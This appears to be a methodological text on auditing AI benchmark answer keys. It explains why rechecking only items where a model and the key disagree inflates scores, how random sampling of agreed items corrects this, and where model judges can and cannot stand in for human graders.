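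A project that reviews only a sample of items to estimate the errors in the full set must give every item some chance of review, including those on which all the models agree. Say a project reviews half of the disputed items and 5% of the others, chosen at random. Each error it finds among the disputed items then counts as two in the estimate, and each error among the others counts as 20. If the undisputed items had no chance of review, the project could not estimate how many errors they contained.

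Those errors can be common. All three of Koomullil's language models differed from the reference label on 3.8% of the sampled descriptions, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. *Wrong Together* (2026) found a similar weakness when models simulated how people in different countries would answer questions. Disagreement among the models was a good sign of error in the estimated difference between two countries, but a weaker sign of error in the estimate for one country. If every model's estimates are too high by the same amount, the error cancels out in the difference but remains in the estimate for each country, and the models still agree.

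### The bias from rechecking only disagreements

If experts recheck only the items on which an AI model differs from the answer key, the model's score can rise but never fall, even though this seems like an efficient way to find wrong keys. Those items already count against the model, so its score rises if the experts correct the key in its favour and stays the same if they confirm the key.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 150 wrong, so its true accuracy is 85%. The key is wrong on 100 questions. Experts then recheck every question on which the model and the key differ, and they always find the right answer. The result depends on how many errors the model and the key have in common:

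| | Independent errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which both are wrong | 15 | 60 |
| Score before rechecking | 78% | 87% |
| Score after rechecking | 86.5% | 91% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Rechecking brings the score much closer to the truth when errors are independent, but if many errors are shared, it raises the score from 2 points too high to 6 points too high.

This follows from the formula for measured accuracy given earlier, a − e + 2c, where a is the true accuracy, e the share of wrong labels and c the share of items on which both the model and the label are wrong. Rechecking the disagreements corrects every wrong label except the shared ones, which adds e − c to the score:

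score after rechecking = (a − e + 2c) + (e − c) = a + c

The corrected score is too high by the fraction of items that the model and the answer key both get wrong. It is closer to the true score than the original score only if the model repeats fewer than a third of the key's errors.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises against using it to estimate a test's accuracy. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by resolving only the disagreements between a new test and an old one, even with a perfect third test. The third test can show which of the two was right more often, but not by how much.

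Some researchers follow this advice. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compares a new test for respiratory infections with another test. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers did not change any results because they had not retested the samples on which the first two tests agreed.

AI evaluations don't always take the same care. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and rechecked only the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly according to the answer key. It found and corrected two errors in the key, but would have missed any error that two or more models had matched.

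This kind of review can also favour the models that took part in it. A newer model will lose a point if it correctly answers a question on which the older models matched a wrong key.

### Sampling the items that agree

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the items on which the model and the key agree. In the example with many shared errors, they agree on 870 questions and differ on 130. Suppose experts recheck all 130 and a random 200 of the 870. They should find about 14 shared errors in the sample, which suggests about 61 among all 870. The estimated accuracy is then

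(870 − 61 + 40) / 1,000 = 84.9%

where the 40 are questions on which the model was right and the key was wrong. Sampling adds a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. At $150 per item for three half-hour readings, checking 330 questions costs $49,500, compared with $150,000 for all 1,000.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) worked out the statistics of this approach for medical tests in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*. In their invented example, a new test and an imperfect older one each classify 3,000 samples. Judged against the older test, the new one detects 90% of disease cases. Resolving only the disagreements would raise that estimate to 98.6%. A perfect check of 200 samples from each of the four combinations of results gives an estimate of 95.6%. This estimate, from 800 checks, is as precise as one from about 1,450 checks of samples chosen without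 regard to the two tests' results.

Experts should see the agreed and disputed items mixed together, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they may look harder for mistakes in the disputed ones. Checking a sample of agreed items is useful, but even if experts find no errors in 200 of them, up to about 1.5% of all agreed items could still be wrong.

The FDA also says the check itself must be a reference standard, meaning the best available way of establishing the truth. When only a second panel is available, the sample shows how many labels new experts would change, not how many are wrong.

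### Replacing an expert with a model judge

A model judge is an AI model that grades answers in place of a person. Using one is easiest to defend when people have already settled the reference label and the judge only has to decide whether an answer matches it. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a model judge compared answers to Korean university entrance exam questions with the official key. Where a simple rule could extract the final answer unambiguously, the judge's grade differed from the rule's on only 20 of 44,982 answers. This check covered only whole-number answers, so people would still need to check a sample of the fractions and formulas.

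A model judge can also do a first review of a test. Truong and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to look for faults in 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of its objections were right. But about 28 of the roughly 30 faulty questions had grading errors, such as a program that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", and only about one had a wrong answer key. The result supports using a model to find formatting problems, but gives little evidence about whether it can find wrong answers to hard science questions. In FrontierMath's AI-assisted audit, people reviewed the problems before Epoch AI released a corrected version.

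Replacing an expert's opinion is harder to justify. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The gap is small, and random errors largely average out over many comparisons. But if the grader consistently scores one model's style higher, more comparisons will make the wrong result look more certain.

Wang and colleagues found that model judges ranked programs fairly well but scored them too low, and were poor at recognising high-quality code among working programs. The study used DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may do better. In CR-Bench-v2, three AI judges gave similar scores for known bugs but very different scores for how useful the comments were.

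Model judges are also less reliable at explaining errors than at finding them. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), they agreed with people much less about why an answer failed than about whether it was correct. Kappa for the reasons was only 0.18, even after excluding a round of questions that included two corrupted translations. Those translations also made the judge look far more biased than it was, so people should read the questions behind a disagreement before blaming the judge.

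A project that uses a model judge should still have people establish the answer key and grade a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including answers it accepted. Each AI system under test needs its own sample, because the judge may accept a larger share of wrong answers from some systems than from others. Suppose two systems each have 70% of their answers accepted, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers from both. If it accepts 15% of the first system's wrong answers and 30% of the second's, their true accuracies are about 69% and 62%.
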